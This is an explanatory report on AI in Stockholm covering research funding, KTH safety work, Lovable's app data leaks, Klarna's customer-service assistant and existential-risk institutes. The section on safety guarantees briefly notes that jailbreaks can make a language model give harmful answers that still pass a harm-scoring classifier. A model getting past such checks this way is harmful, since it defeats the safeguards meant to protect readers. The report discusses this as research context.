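# AI in Stockholm: research, companies and work on existential risk

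## KTH, its partners and the Wallenberg research money

Stockholm is the centre of artificial intelligence (AI) in Sweden. KTH Royal Institute of Technology is in the city, and its alumni are among the founders of Stockholm's AI companies. These companies include Lovable, which sells a tool for building software, and Legora, which sells one for lawyers. Older firms, including the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson and the truck maker Scania, do research with KTH. In its AI action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the Swedish government backs a Nordic-Baltic AI centre with its coordinating office in Stockholm.

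Universities and a research institute in Stockholm do AI research with money from a private foundation, the state and industry. Companies in the city turn AI models into products. Several institutes and funders study global risks, which is unusual for a city of this size. Scientists and activists have also issued warnings about AI and campaigned for limits on it in Stockholm.

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good.

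### From the foundation to the laboratory

Sweden's largest individual research programme is the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), which began in 2015 with Linköping University as host. WASP puts its total funding at SEK 7.2 billion for a period that runs to at least 2034, or about SEK 360 million a year over twenty years. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private research funder, gives SEK 6.2 billion of this, and the partner universities and Swedish industry add the rest.

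Older budget totals still circulate and are easily confused with the current one. KTH's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, WASP* lists SEK 6.2 billion as the budget of the whole programme and 2031 as the earliest end date. SEK 6.2 billion is now the foundation's contribution alone.

KTH is one of WASP's six partner universities, with Chalmers, Linköping, Lund, Umeå and, since February 2026, Uppsala (Uppsala University, 2026). KTH gives no figure for its share of the money, and there may be no fixed share, since WASP selects research projects in open competition. The programme's leadership shows KTH's weight more clearly. When the foundation added a billion kronor for AI in 2017 (Linköping University, 2017), KTH professors took charge of both branches. Danica Kragic Jensfelt led the larger one, on machine learning, and Johan Håstad led the one on the mathematics behind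 AI, according to Electronic Specifier's *Billion investment in research on artificial intelligence*.

Most of the research happens through doctoral projects. A professor applies for a doctoral position before finding a student to fill it. In the 2025–2026 round, WASP (2025) opened its call on 3 November 2025, closed it on 30 January 2026 and scheduled decisions for 1 April. Successful applicants had until 13 November 2026 to propose a candidate, so a year can pass between the call and a named student.

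By June 2026, WASP had 488 active doctoral students, and 280 others had defended their theses since the programme began (WASP, 2026). The goal is 600 doctorates, 150 of them in industry, and the programme seems on course to reach it. Anders Ynnerman, who directed WASP for five years until the end of 2024, estimates in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP* that the programme examines one candidate a week on average. That roughly fits the increase from 137 defended theses, the number KTH's Bo Wahlberg gives in slides from about 2024. At one a week, the remaining 320 would take a little over six years, which leaves some margin before 2034.

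Recruitment has gone faster. The plan was to bring at least 80 researchers to Sweden from abroad, and the number had reached 83 by May 2026. WASP offers each of them equipment and funding for doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in the first years after a doctorate), so they can build a group from the start instead of applying for funding for each position.

WASP funds bigger teams through NEST grants, short for novelty, excellence, synergy and teams. In a call on future topics, it offered SEK 140 million for up to seven projects of SEK 20 million each. The suggested topics included AI that builds on physics, the next generation of large general-purpose models, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Seven projects won, according to *WASP satsar 140 miljoner kronor på sju forskningsprojekt* (2026), an article on Techkoll, a Swedish news site where an AI writes the articles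 and a person reviews them. The projects start in January 2027 or later.

WASP also runs research arenas, where companies lend technical platforms that academics could not normally use. About 80 companies and organisations take part in the programme in some way. It is less clear that the skills WASP develops reach the rest of the economy. Ynnerman concedes that large companies can generally hire the people they need while small and medium-sized ones struggle, though they might gain the most. Wahlberg's list of people from KTH who recently earned doctorates through WASP includes one at the drug maker AstraZeneca, one at Scania and two who were looking for postdoc positions. These few cases are consistent with Ynnerman's concern but are weak evidence for it.

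Public money matters too. The government has told Vinnova, the state innovation agency, to spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 on a programme for advanced digitalisation. That is well above WASP's yearly average, although the programme is aimed at industrial use and covers more than AI.

### The Swedish language model and Berzelius

In February 2026 WASP took on a project to build a large AI language model for Swedish, announced in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026). Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and two other ministers joined the project's press presentation. The team consists of researchers from eight universities. Authors, book publishers and news organisations contribute edited text for training, on the understanding that the project respects copyright. WASP pays up to SEK 30 million, and its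 total contribution may reach SEK 40 million. The project uses Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University that the foundation also paid for.

One argument for the project is that Swedish agencies, schools and media need a model that understands Swedish institutions as well as the language. Another is that a country that trains its own model learns every stage of the work, from preparing data to running the finished system. Both seem reasonable. But the project's SEK 40 million would pay for only two NEST projects, and is about half a per cent of WASP's budget. Even with the computing and the text added, this suggests a specialised model rather than a rival to the large general ones. The foundation speaks of a "safe, ethical, and sustainable solution", but it named no test for these qualities and no release date.

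Other public bodies are also working to meet this need. The National Library already has its own language models, and the government asked it to prepare them for wider use in the public sector and deliver a final report by June 2026. The National Archives received extra money to digitise Swedish material that others can use to train models. It is unclear how these efforts will fit together with the WASP model.

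### Digital Futures

KTH, Stockholm University and the research institute RISE set up Digital Futures as a joint Stockholm centre for research on digital technology. Its twelve partners include the City of Stockholm, Region Stockholm, Ericsson, Saab, Scania and AstraZeneca. Its grants are much smaller than those of WASP, a national programme, and more closely tied to what the partners want.

On 22 October 2026 Digital Futures (2026) announced funding for eight research pairs and four projects with outside partners. A research pair is two researchers from different KTH schools or different institutions, each normally no more than 12 years past the doctorate. *Research Pairs Projects 2026* (Digital Futures, 2026) set a limit of five pair projects, so the centre funded three more than its call allowed. Each pair can receive at most SEK 2 million over two years, in equal halves, which makes up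 to SEK 16 million for all eight.

Digital Futures gives up to SEK 4.5 million to a partner project, and the companies or public bodies involved must match the grant (*Industrial Partner Projects*, 2026). A member of the centre's partnership programme may contribute part of its share in staff time or equipment, as long as this does not exceed its cash contribution. A sole partner matching a full grant must therefore contribute at least SEK 2.25 million in cash. External evaluators judge the proposals, and then a board for industry and society recommends which to fund. This arrangement should filter out work that no company has a use for. It probably also makes the scheme a poor fit for research whose benefits go to the public at large, including much AI safety research.

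Earlier in the year the centre funded 12 postdoctoral projects from 160 applications, with SEK 2.4 million each. Only some are about AI. The topics include heat supply in buildings, detecting small drones, and how students keep control of their learning when they use generative AI.

### What KTH studies, and what it does not

Machine learning and robotics are the most familiar part of KTH's work. The Swedish Maritime Robotics Centre builds underwater robots with Saab and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration. The centre's latest funding period is seven years, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Sweden*. In another project, three KTH researchers developed an acoustic detector that recognises vehicles with studded tyres. A new study recorded more than 300,000 violations each winter on one Stockholm street where such tyres are banned.

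Researchers in trustworthy AI, a different line of work, study whether a system is reliable, withstands attack and can be proven to stay within set limits. Jenni Reuben at KTH studies how to tell that an AI system is approaching the edge of the situations it was designed for, where good test results are no longer a reliable guide. KTH also coordinates BRIGHTER, a trusted AI project listed by the state agency Vinnova. In September 2025 the university hosted the 44th edition of a conference on computer safety, which drew nearly 200 people from more than 20 countries, according to Digital Futures' *SafeComp 2025* (2025). The speakers included Trent Victor of the self-driving car company Waymo and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. This research community grew out of work on vehicles, machinery and other equipment that can injure people.

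This work has begun to include language models. In June 2026 Digital Futures (2026) approved seven one-year seed projects of SEK 500,000 each, one of them titled "Jailbreaking AI". Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model breaks the rules its developer gave it. Henriette Cramer, who used to lead responsible AI at the music company Spotify, gave an online seminar for the centre in February 2026. In the abstract of Digital Futures' *Safe(r) AI* (2026), she argues that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, has no standard procedure, and that this leaves safety teams unsure how to evaluate their systems.

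Alignment research is the study of how to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is capable enough to hide that it does not. KTH appears to have no group dedicated to alignment or to the broader risks of advanced AI. None of the 19 postdoctoral and seed projects that Digital Futures funded in the summer of 2026 has the subject in its title. Individual researchers may well work on it within broader groups, and philosophers trained at KTH study catastrophic risk at other institutes. The centre's most closely related grant is for the jailbreaking project, which receives one fortieth of the funding of a NEST.

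### A safety guarantee for a robot

KTH has a strong tradition in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and this is where safety claims come with proofs. One of the field's tools is the control barrier function. Take a machine whose state x changes over time and whose controller can choose an input, such as a motor command. The designer writes down a function h(x) that is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative where it is unsafe. In its simplest form, h is a control barrier function if at every safe state the controller has some input that satisfies

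dh/dt ≥ −k · h(x)

for a fixed constant k greater than zero. The machine may move towards the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach. If the controller always picks an input that meets the condition, a machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

For a robot that drives towards a wall, let h be the distance d to the wall. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ k · d. With k = 1 per second, the robot may move at 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. If it always drives at the limit, its distance is d(t) = d(0) · e^(−kt), so it keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it. Starting from 2 m, it is 0.74 m away after one second, 0.27 m after two and 0.10 m after three.

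Engineers can place this rule between the route-planning software and the motors. At a distance of 2 m, the rule passes a 1 m/s command unchanged but reduces a 3 m/s command to 2 m/s. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof does not depend on how the planner works.

The proof does depend on the description of the robot. The rule above assumes that the distance readings are correct and that the controller can change the speed instantly. A heavy robot that can slow down by only 0.5 m/s each second needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, and it would hit the wall despite obeying the rule up to that point. The designer has to build the stopping distance into the barrier, for example with h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the robot's maximum deceleration. This is harder, but it is ordinary engineering, since a person can measure the brakes.

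A language model has no similar quantity to measure. Whether its text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A description of a software flaw helps both the person who maintains the program and the person who wants to break into it. Nobody can write down a function h that is positive for every safe answer and negative for every harmful one, and nobody has equations for how readers will act. Developers can train a second model to score answers for harm and block those with bad scores. This is a useful precaution, but any guarantee would cover only the score, not the harm itself, and a successful jailbreak can produce a harmful answer that gets a good score.

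Narrower guarantees still hold when a language model gives the robot its orders. The barrier at the motors still keeps the robot from hitting the wall, but it doesn't prevent the robot from taking the wrong medicine to the wrong patient.

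## AI companies: Lovable, Legora, Sana and Klarna

Lovable, the fastest-growing of Stockholm's AI companies, sells a tool for vibe coding, in which a user describes software in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. Legora makes AI tools for lawyers, and Sana makes them for large employers. Klarna, a payments company founded in 2005, uses AI in its own operations, and its claims about replacing staff with AI have drawn attention far outside Sweden.

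### How Lovable makes an app

A Lovable user types a description of an app, such as an online shop that sells candles and lets customers look up their orders. A large language model writes the code, and the user asks for changes in the same chat until the pages look right. Lovable connects the app to a database for customer and order records, most often one from another company, Supabase. When the user presses publish, anyone can visit the app online.

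Lovable relies on other companies' models to write the code. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, presents Lovable as a customer in a case study. Lovable's *The model picker is a dead end* (2026) argues that users should not have to choose a model, since one that is good at tracing bugs may be poor at design. Lovable chooses for them, and it also trains some open-source models further.

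Investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion in July 2025 and $6.6 billion that December, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. In August 2026 it raised another $400 million at a $13.3 billion valuation, Reuters reported in *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026).

Lovable's sales have grown faster than its valuation. The company reports annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A year after the launch in November 2024, this had reached $200 million. By June 2026 it was $500 million and the company had 146 employees, according to Stan (2026) in *Lovable*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it* that co-founder Fabian Hedin put it at $600 million on 23 September, which is about $50 million a month. The August valuation was roughly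 22 times annualised revenue, down from 33 times in December. These revenue figures all come from Lovable, and Stan describes the June figure as unaudited. They leave out costs, including the bill for outside models, and don't show how many customers will still be paying in a year.

### Who can read the orders

Apps that Lovable connects to Supabase let the visitor's browser query the database directly, whereas on many websites a program on a server decides which data to fetch. By design, anyone can find the key the browser uses in the page's code, but the key alone should not be enough to read private data. Access rules inside the database protect that data. They are known as row-level security because they apply to each row of a table separately.

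In the candle shop, a customer called Anna opens her orders page. Her browser requests her rows from the database, and the page shows three orders, so everything looks right to her and the shop's owner. But Anna can copy the request, delete the part that limits it to her own orders, and send it again. If the table has no access rule, the database returns every order in the shop, with names and addresses. Anyone with the public key can send the same request, even without an account.

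The missing rule can be as short as this:

auth.uid() = user_id

The database then returns a row only if the signed-in user's identity matches the one stored in that row. Anna gets her three orders however she words the request, and a stranger gets nothing. The rule applies regardless of what code the language model wrote for the pages, but it has to be correct. A faulty rule might let everyone in, or restrict who can read a table but not who can change it.

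Some security specialists would avoid this design altogether. In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), Alex Stamos, the security chief of SentinelOne, says that an app should fetch data for its users instead of giving them direct access to the database. He thinks direct access can be safe, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low".

### What researchers found in the apps

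Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed the problem on 20 March 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing a request, Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's own showcase, recorded their database requests and altered them to fetch everything. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that the script got data it should not have received from 170 projects, or 10.3%. The data included personal and financial information, as well as secret keys that would let a stranger run up charges on other services.

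Palmer's employer had a commercial interest in the result, but the method is simple and the count is specific. The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it probably missed some faults in the sampled apps. Because the showcase is not a random selection of Lovable apps, 10.3% is not an estimate of the share of all Lovable apps with these faults.

Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received Palmer's report. A month later it released a security scan, but it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. When Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May, the site had rules for signed-in users, but Palmer could get around them by removing the part of the request that identified the user. Palmer then added a record that marked an unpaid order as paid.

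Five days later the flaw received a public number, CVE-2025-48757, in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes a flaw that lets people without an account read and write data. NIST lists it as disputed, because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app. That April, however, the company had told users that a site built with Lovable was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread it recommended that people with sensitive data get a human security review.

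In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. The worst was a reversed login check, which blocked people who had signed in and gave strangers full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records, according to The Next Web, and Lovable's support team closed Khan's ticket without answering it.

The fault revealed in April was in Lovable's own platform. Anyone with a free account could read the source code of other users' public projects and their chats with the AI, where some had pasted passwords and keys. A researcher first reported the fault on 3 March and went public 48 days later, after Lovable had protected new projects but left existing ones open. Lovable first denied a breach and called the access intentional. The Stack reported that Lovable later admitted it had made chats private by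 default in December, then accidentally exposed those on public projects again in February. Lovable also blamed HackerOne, the company that handles its bug reports, and then partly apologised.

In May the Israeli security company Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable or one of three other services. Many may be public intentionally, but about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Lovable objected that Red Access had sent no web addresses it could check. Red Access also found sites built with Lovable that imitated brands such as Bank of America and FedEx to collect personal information. Lovable said it had begun to remove them.

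In the largest study of Lovable apps, published in November 2026, the Hamburg security company Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, collected 159,041 Lovable projects from a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the first page of 24,664 sites sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in, and that on 7,403 of these sites the entries included email addresses. One dataset held more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

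A shop has to send its product list to every visitor, so most of the 24,664 sites may be working as their owners intended. Some of the email addresses are public contacts or test data. Crissy Field also sells security reviews, which gives it a commercial interest in finding leaks. The projects in the archive are not a representative sample, and comparing the results with Palmer's 10.3% would mean little because the two studies counted different things. Still, the studies together make it hard to regard the leaks as a few isolated mistakes.

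Lovable told Handelsblatt that the whole industry has this problem, and there is good evidence that it does. According to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026), the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and over half of them held personal data. UpGuard blames apps that AI coding agents built. Lovable can still do something about the problem, even if its competitors share it.

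Since June 2026, Lovable has scanned each app for 10 to 15 seconds before it goes online (Lovable, 2026). The scan looks for missing access rules and for rules that let everyone in, which the 2025 version did not catch. It doesn't check the app's code for logic errors, such as Khan's backwards login. A deeper scan does, but it takes a few minutes and is optional. According to Lovable's documentation, users who get a critical warning can usually publish anyway. Administrators can block this, and the block is on by default for new Enterprise customers, who are the most likely to have their own security staff.

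### Should people who cannot program publish software?

By Lovable's count, about 80% of the people who build with it have no technical background. The best argument for letting them build software is that they know the problem. Hedin's example is a sales leader at Uber Eats who knew the whole process of pitching to restaurants and used Lovable to make a tool that writes a pitch for each one. Changing the tool takes about ten minutes, while similar changes used to wait months for an engineer. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) also describes Nico Wittenberg, who first had the idea for a travel app 14 years ago, could not afford a team of engineers, and eventually built it alone. In a user survey, nearly eight in ten respondents were building something they hoped to earn money from, and over a third of those, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, already did.

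Lovable chose these stories and does not say how many projects failed. The benefit is still easy to believe, because many of these users would otherwise have had no software at all or a spreadsheet, which can also leak data.

The case against is that the builder can't tell a safe app from an unsafe one, because both look the same on the screen, as in the candle shop. The people harmed by a mistake are mostly the app's customers, who never chose Lovable and may not know that an AI wrote the code. Albergotti suggests that platforms keep amateur apps in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an app can do, and make anyone who takes an app out of it responsible for the consequences. Some users would then lose features they want. A smaller step would be to make the block on critical warnings the default for every app that stores personal data. This would stop some of the worst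 cases with little inconvenience to anyone else. A holiday planner without user accounts, for example, doesn't need the block and wouldn't be affected.

### Legora, Sana and the pull of the United States

Legora's product helps lawyers search, review and draft documents. At the end of 2025 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.8 billion, the same as Lovable's that July. Sana made staff training software and AI assistants that answer questions using a company's own documents. Workday, an American company that sells software for personnel and finance departments, bought Sana in November 2025 for $1.1 billion.

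A Fortune commentary written from Sana's side of the deal attributes Sweden's success partly to founders with degrees from KTH and the Stockholm School of Economics, and to earlier successes such as Skype and Spotify, whose owners reinvested their money. According to the commentary, though, Swedish companies still depend on American investors once they grow large.

This dependence is behind the debate about whether such companies will stay. The Scaleup Europe Fund, a €5 billion EU fund managed by the Swedish firm EQT, led Lovable's August funding round together with the American firm Menlo Ventures. Dina (2026) reports in *It's still day zero* that Victor Englesson, a partner at EQT, argues that companies like Lovable face a powerful pull to move their headquarters or list their shares in the United States if their backers are mostly American. EQT makes money from such investments, so it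 has an interest in the argument.

Some of the ownership, listings and senior posts of Stockholm's AI companies have moved to the United States, but these companies' cases don't show an exodus of engineers. An American buyer acquired Sana. Klarna listed its shares in New York in September 2025 and will look for a finance chief based in the United States to replace Niclas Neglén, who leaves at the start of 2027 (Pizzolato, 2026, *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*). Lovable remains in Stockholm and plans to have about 450 employees by the end of 2026, three times as many as in June. European shareholders may help to keep its head office there, but they do not make the company less dependent on American models.

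### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and many contact it about refunds and bills. On 27 February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. It also said customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same question 25% less often. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

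The figure of 700 agents is a calculation, not a headcount. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people. Klarna's much lower figure makes sense if agents handle several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes include time spent waiting. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said at the time that outside firms employed about 3,000 agents on its behalf. The assistant took two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of those agents' work, so it probably got the short, easy questions.

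Those agents were employed by the outside firm, so Klarna's own headcount stays the same when it needs fewer of them. The firm can move them to another client or let them go.

Klarna's own staff shrank for other reasons. In late 2023 the company stopped hiring except for engineers. A year later Siemiatkowski said it had gone from about 4,500 employees to 3,500, because roughly a fifth leave in a normal year and Klarna was not replacing them. Its stock market prospectus shows a fall from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. In November 2025 Klarna reported 2,907 employees, 47% fewer than at the end of 2022.

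Layoffs explain little of the fall in Klarna's headcount from 5,527 to the 3,422 in its prospectus. Klarna dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, but that was before the count of 5,527 and six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Departures at the normal rate are almost enough to explain the fall. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 3,537 of the 5,527 remain after two years.

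Klarna shed about 1,000 of these jobs in 2023, before its AI assistant's first month and mostly before its hiring freeze, so AI probably explains few of them. AI could be the main reason for the other 1,600 or so, about 60% of the fall. Revenue kept growing as the staff shrank, which fits Siemiatkowski's view that AI lets fewer people do more. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Klarna was cutting costs after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Its valuation had dropped from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022, and investors wanted profits. A company under that pressure would have cut staff without AI, though perhaps not as many. AI's share of the fall is therefore probably well below 60%, but it can't be determined from Klarna's published figures.

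In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents who could work from home at flexible hours, such as students and people in rural areas, and promised that customers could always reach a person. Many news reports called this a reversal.

Klarna did change its policy. It had presented the assistant as equal to people, and then its chief executive conceded that customers needed people too. But the new scheme started as a small pilot, and Klarna did not switch the assistant off or rebuild its staff. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Pizzolato reports that the company lowered its forecast in August 2026 and its shares plunged, but a lender's forecast can weaken for many reasons,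 so this is poor evidence about its chatbot.

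## Institutes and funders that study catastrophic risk

Klarna's figures don't show how many jobs AI replaces in a single company. PRESCIENT, a new centre at Stockholm's Institute for Futures Studies, plans to forecast how AI will affect work, inequality and social cohesion in whole societies. Researchers at the institute also study whether humanity will survive its own technology.

Three other organizations in the Stockholm area work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. The Global Challenges Foundation has funded ideas for global governance. The Astralis Foundation works on safe AI, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies how AI affects war and nuclear weapons.

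### From a government secretariat to the Mimir Center

In 1971 the Swedish government asked a commission under the cabinet minister Alva Myrdal how the country should study the future. The commission's advice led to a Secretariat for Futures Studies in 1973, which at first answered to the Prime Minister's Office. In 1987 the government made it an independent institute, now called the Institute for Futures Studies, according to the institute's *History of the Institute*. Its researchers have mostly studied Swedish society, including working life, ageing, welfare and segregation. In 2024 the institute ran 74 projects and did SEK 74 million of research, up from 62 million the year before. That is about a fifth of what WASP spends in an average year, and it covers all the institute's subjects, which range from migration to photography.

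Since 2023 the institute has had a separate centre for its work on humanity's long-term prospects, the Mimir Center. Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, counts it among the centres that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had just closed after 19 years, helped inspire. The two are also linked through Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Oxford institute almost from its start and then joined Mimir.

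The Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* dates the centre to 2023–2025. The philosopher Karim Jebari led it first, followed by Joe Roussos. The money came through Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors. Mimir's research questions included the use of outer space, social collapse, relations between humans and animals, and decisions under great uncertainty. AI was not one of the six headings, although "emulated minds" comes close. Jebari has also been developing a board game at Mimir to teach policymakers about its findings.

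Sandberg's research at the institute centres on risks that are unlikely but would do enormous damage, according to unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*. In 2025 Sandberg led a project on the limits of technology, with money from the Sätila Foundation. Its two concrete cases were AI and whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. Sandberg has also been working on a book, *Grand Futures*, about what a civilisation could do if it lasted. In an interview with Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the suggested way to guard a civilisation against bad luck was to have several copies of it, far enough apart for one to resettle the space another had lost.

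### What PRESCIENT plans to do

PRESCIENT has a broader remit than Mimir and a much more practical one. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT*, the centre's plan has four parts, which it calls pillars:

- Quantitative forecasts of how AI and other new technologies will affect jobs, the economy, inequality and social cohesion.
- Work in ethics, political theory and decision theory on which of the possible futures are acceptable.
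- Policy scenarios and recommendations for decision-makers in Sweden, the EU and elsewhere.
- A laboratory where engineers turn the results into open-source models, simulations and other tools.

Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher, and Pontus Strimling, a sociologist, lead the centre, which has 18 researchers including them. Most of the 18 are philosophers and social scientists, and six come from Mimir's team of nine. Only three are listed with a technical field (engineering, computer science and applied mathematics), so the laboratory will need people the centre has not yet named.

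PRESCIENT expects to get most of its money from long-term grants, which should protect its choice of subjects from commercial pressure. It will also do projects with companies, under neutrality clauses meant to keep the research independent. The centre has not said what the clauses contain or who would enforce them. The intended partners include the AI developer DeepMind and the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. A partner like DeepMind can show the researchers systems that outsiders never see, but it also has a stake in their conclusions.

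PRESCIENT has leaders, a team and a plan, but it has not yet announced a finished forecast, policy recommendation or tool. The centre intends to measure its success by media exposure, citations in legislation and research, and the use of its software. These are reasonable measures for a think tank, but they don't measure whether its forecasts were right. The centre could test that directly, because it promises to state how uncertain each forecast is. If it gives ranges that should hold in 90% of cases, about 90 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside them. Publishing the actual share every year would give ministers a much better reason to listen to the centre than its media exposure would.

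### Doubts about human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) normally means a machine at least as intelligent as a human. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies, argued in a seminar the institute released in October 2025 that much AGI research starts from the mistaken assumption that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. Hattiangadi thinks developers will probably soon build an "ersatz-AGI", which would imitate intelligent behaviour without the capacities that make up human intelligence, above all the capacity for moral action.

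If anything, this is a reason for concern, because a machine that can find software flaws or run a company does the same damage whether or not it counts as intelligent. If it also lacks any capacity for moral action, its developers cannot rely on a conscience to stop it. Hattiangadi's answer is a blueprint for a true AGI that could act morally. It is difficult to test whether anyone has built one, because a good enough imitation would give the same answers. The institute's Cogito Machina project, which runs from 2025 to 2028, is about how anyone could know that a system has AGI.

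Jebari is examining the implicit assumptions in the debate on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in a project led by the political scientist Eva Erman. Jebari has also written a defence of an important but little-examined idea in the study of catastrophic risk, and is not a sceptic about such risk in general.

### The time of perils

Many people who work on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils". They think technology has made extinction much more likely than it used to be, but that if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Few in the field dispute that technology has raised the risk, but they disagree about whether it will later fall and stay low. A simple model shows how much depends on this second claim.

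Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, developed the model, and Harris, in *Summary*, also credits Thomas Adamczewski. David Thorstad uses it in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that preventing extinction is worth less than many people think. Let every century that humanity survives have the same value v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r) multiplied by itself i times, so the expected value of the future is

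V = v · [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v · (1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one (0.8/0.2) if the risk is 20% every century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% and changes nothing later. If humanity survives the century, it gains that century and a future worth four more, for a total of five. The policy raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. That is still a great deal of human life, but not the astronomical amount that would outweigh every other good cause. Even removing this century's risk altogether would be worth only one century.

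The same policy is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Surviving this century then brings 1 + 999 = 1,000 centuries, and 2% of 1,000 is 20, which makes the policy 200 times as valuable as before.

How far the risk falls, and when, matters as much as whether it falls. The table uses the same model and the same cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%.

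| What happens to the 20% risk | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| It never falls | 0.1 |
| It falls to 10% after this century | 0.2 |
| It falls to 1% after this century | 2 |
| It falls to 0.1% after this century | 20 |
| It falls to 0.1% after five centuries | 8.3 |
| It falls to 0.1% after ten centuries | 2.8 |
| It falls to 0.1% after twenty centuries | 0.4 |

Even halving the danger for all later centuries raises the value of such a cut only from 0.1 to 0.2. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high can call reducing it astronomically valuable only if they also expect it to fall very far and fairly soon, and finds the existing arguments for such a fall weak. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value, but at 20% risk Thorstad finds that a cut of this size is still worth less than five centuries, even under generous assumptions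 about growth.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* offers a good reply, which is that the cut can be very valuable even if the fall in risk is uncertain. If the fall has a probability of just 10%, and risk otherwise stays constant, the cut is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries, which is 21 times the pessimistic answer. To get back near Thorstad's result, one has to think a lasting fall is almost impossible, which is a strong claim about the next thousand years. However, the reply gives no basis for the 10%, so the case for a time of perils needs some account of what would bring the risk down.

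### Would world governance end the danger?

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a Mimir working paper, argues that the world will probably unite politically in some form, and that unity would remove several of the main causes of extinction risk. The paper uses "world system of governance" to mean a system that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a single world state or a union of countries as closely tied as the members of the EU.

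Jebari and Adler expect unity to lower the risk in three ways. First, it would prevent wars between great powers, which they regard as the only wars likely to involve nuclear weapons on a scale that threatens the species. Second, it would end the rivalry that makes states careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 its biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax. They see the same pressure in a race to build advanced AI, where a country that stops to test its systems fears falling behind. Third, a common authority could deal with problems that no country will pay to solve alone, and could free some of the money spent on armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023.

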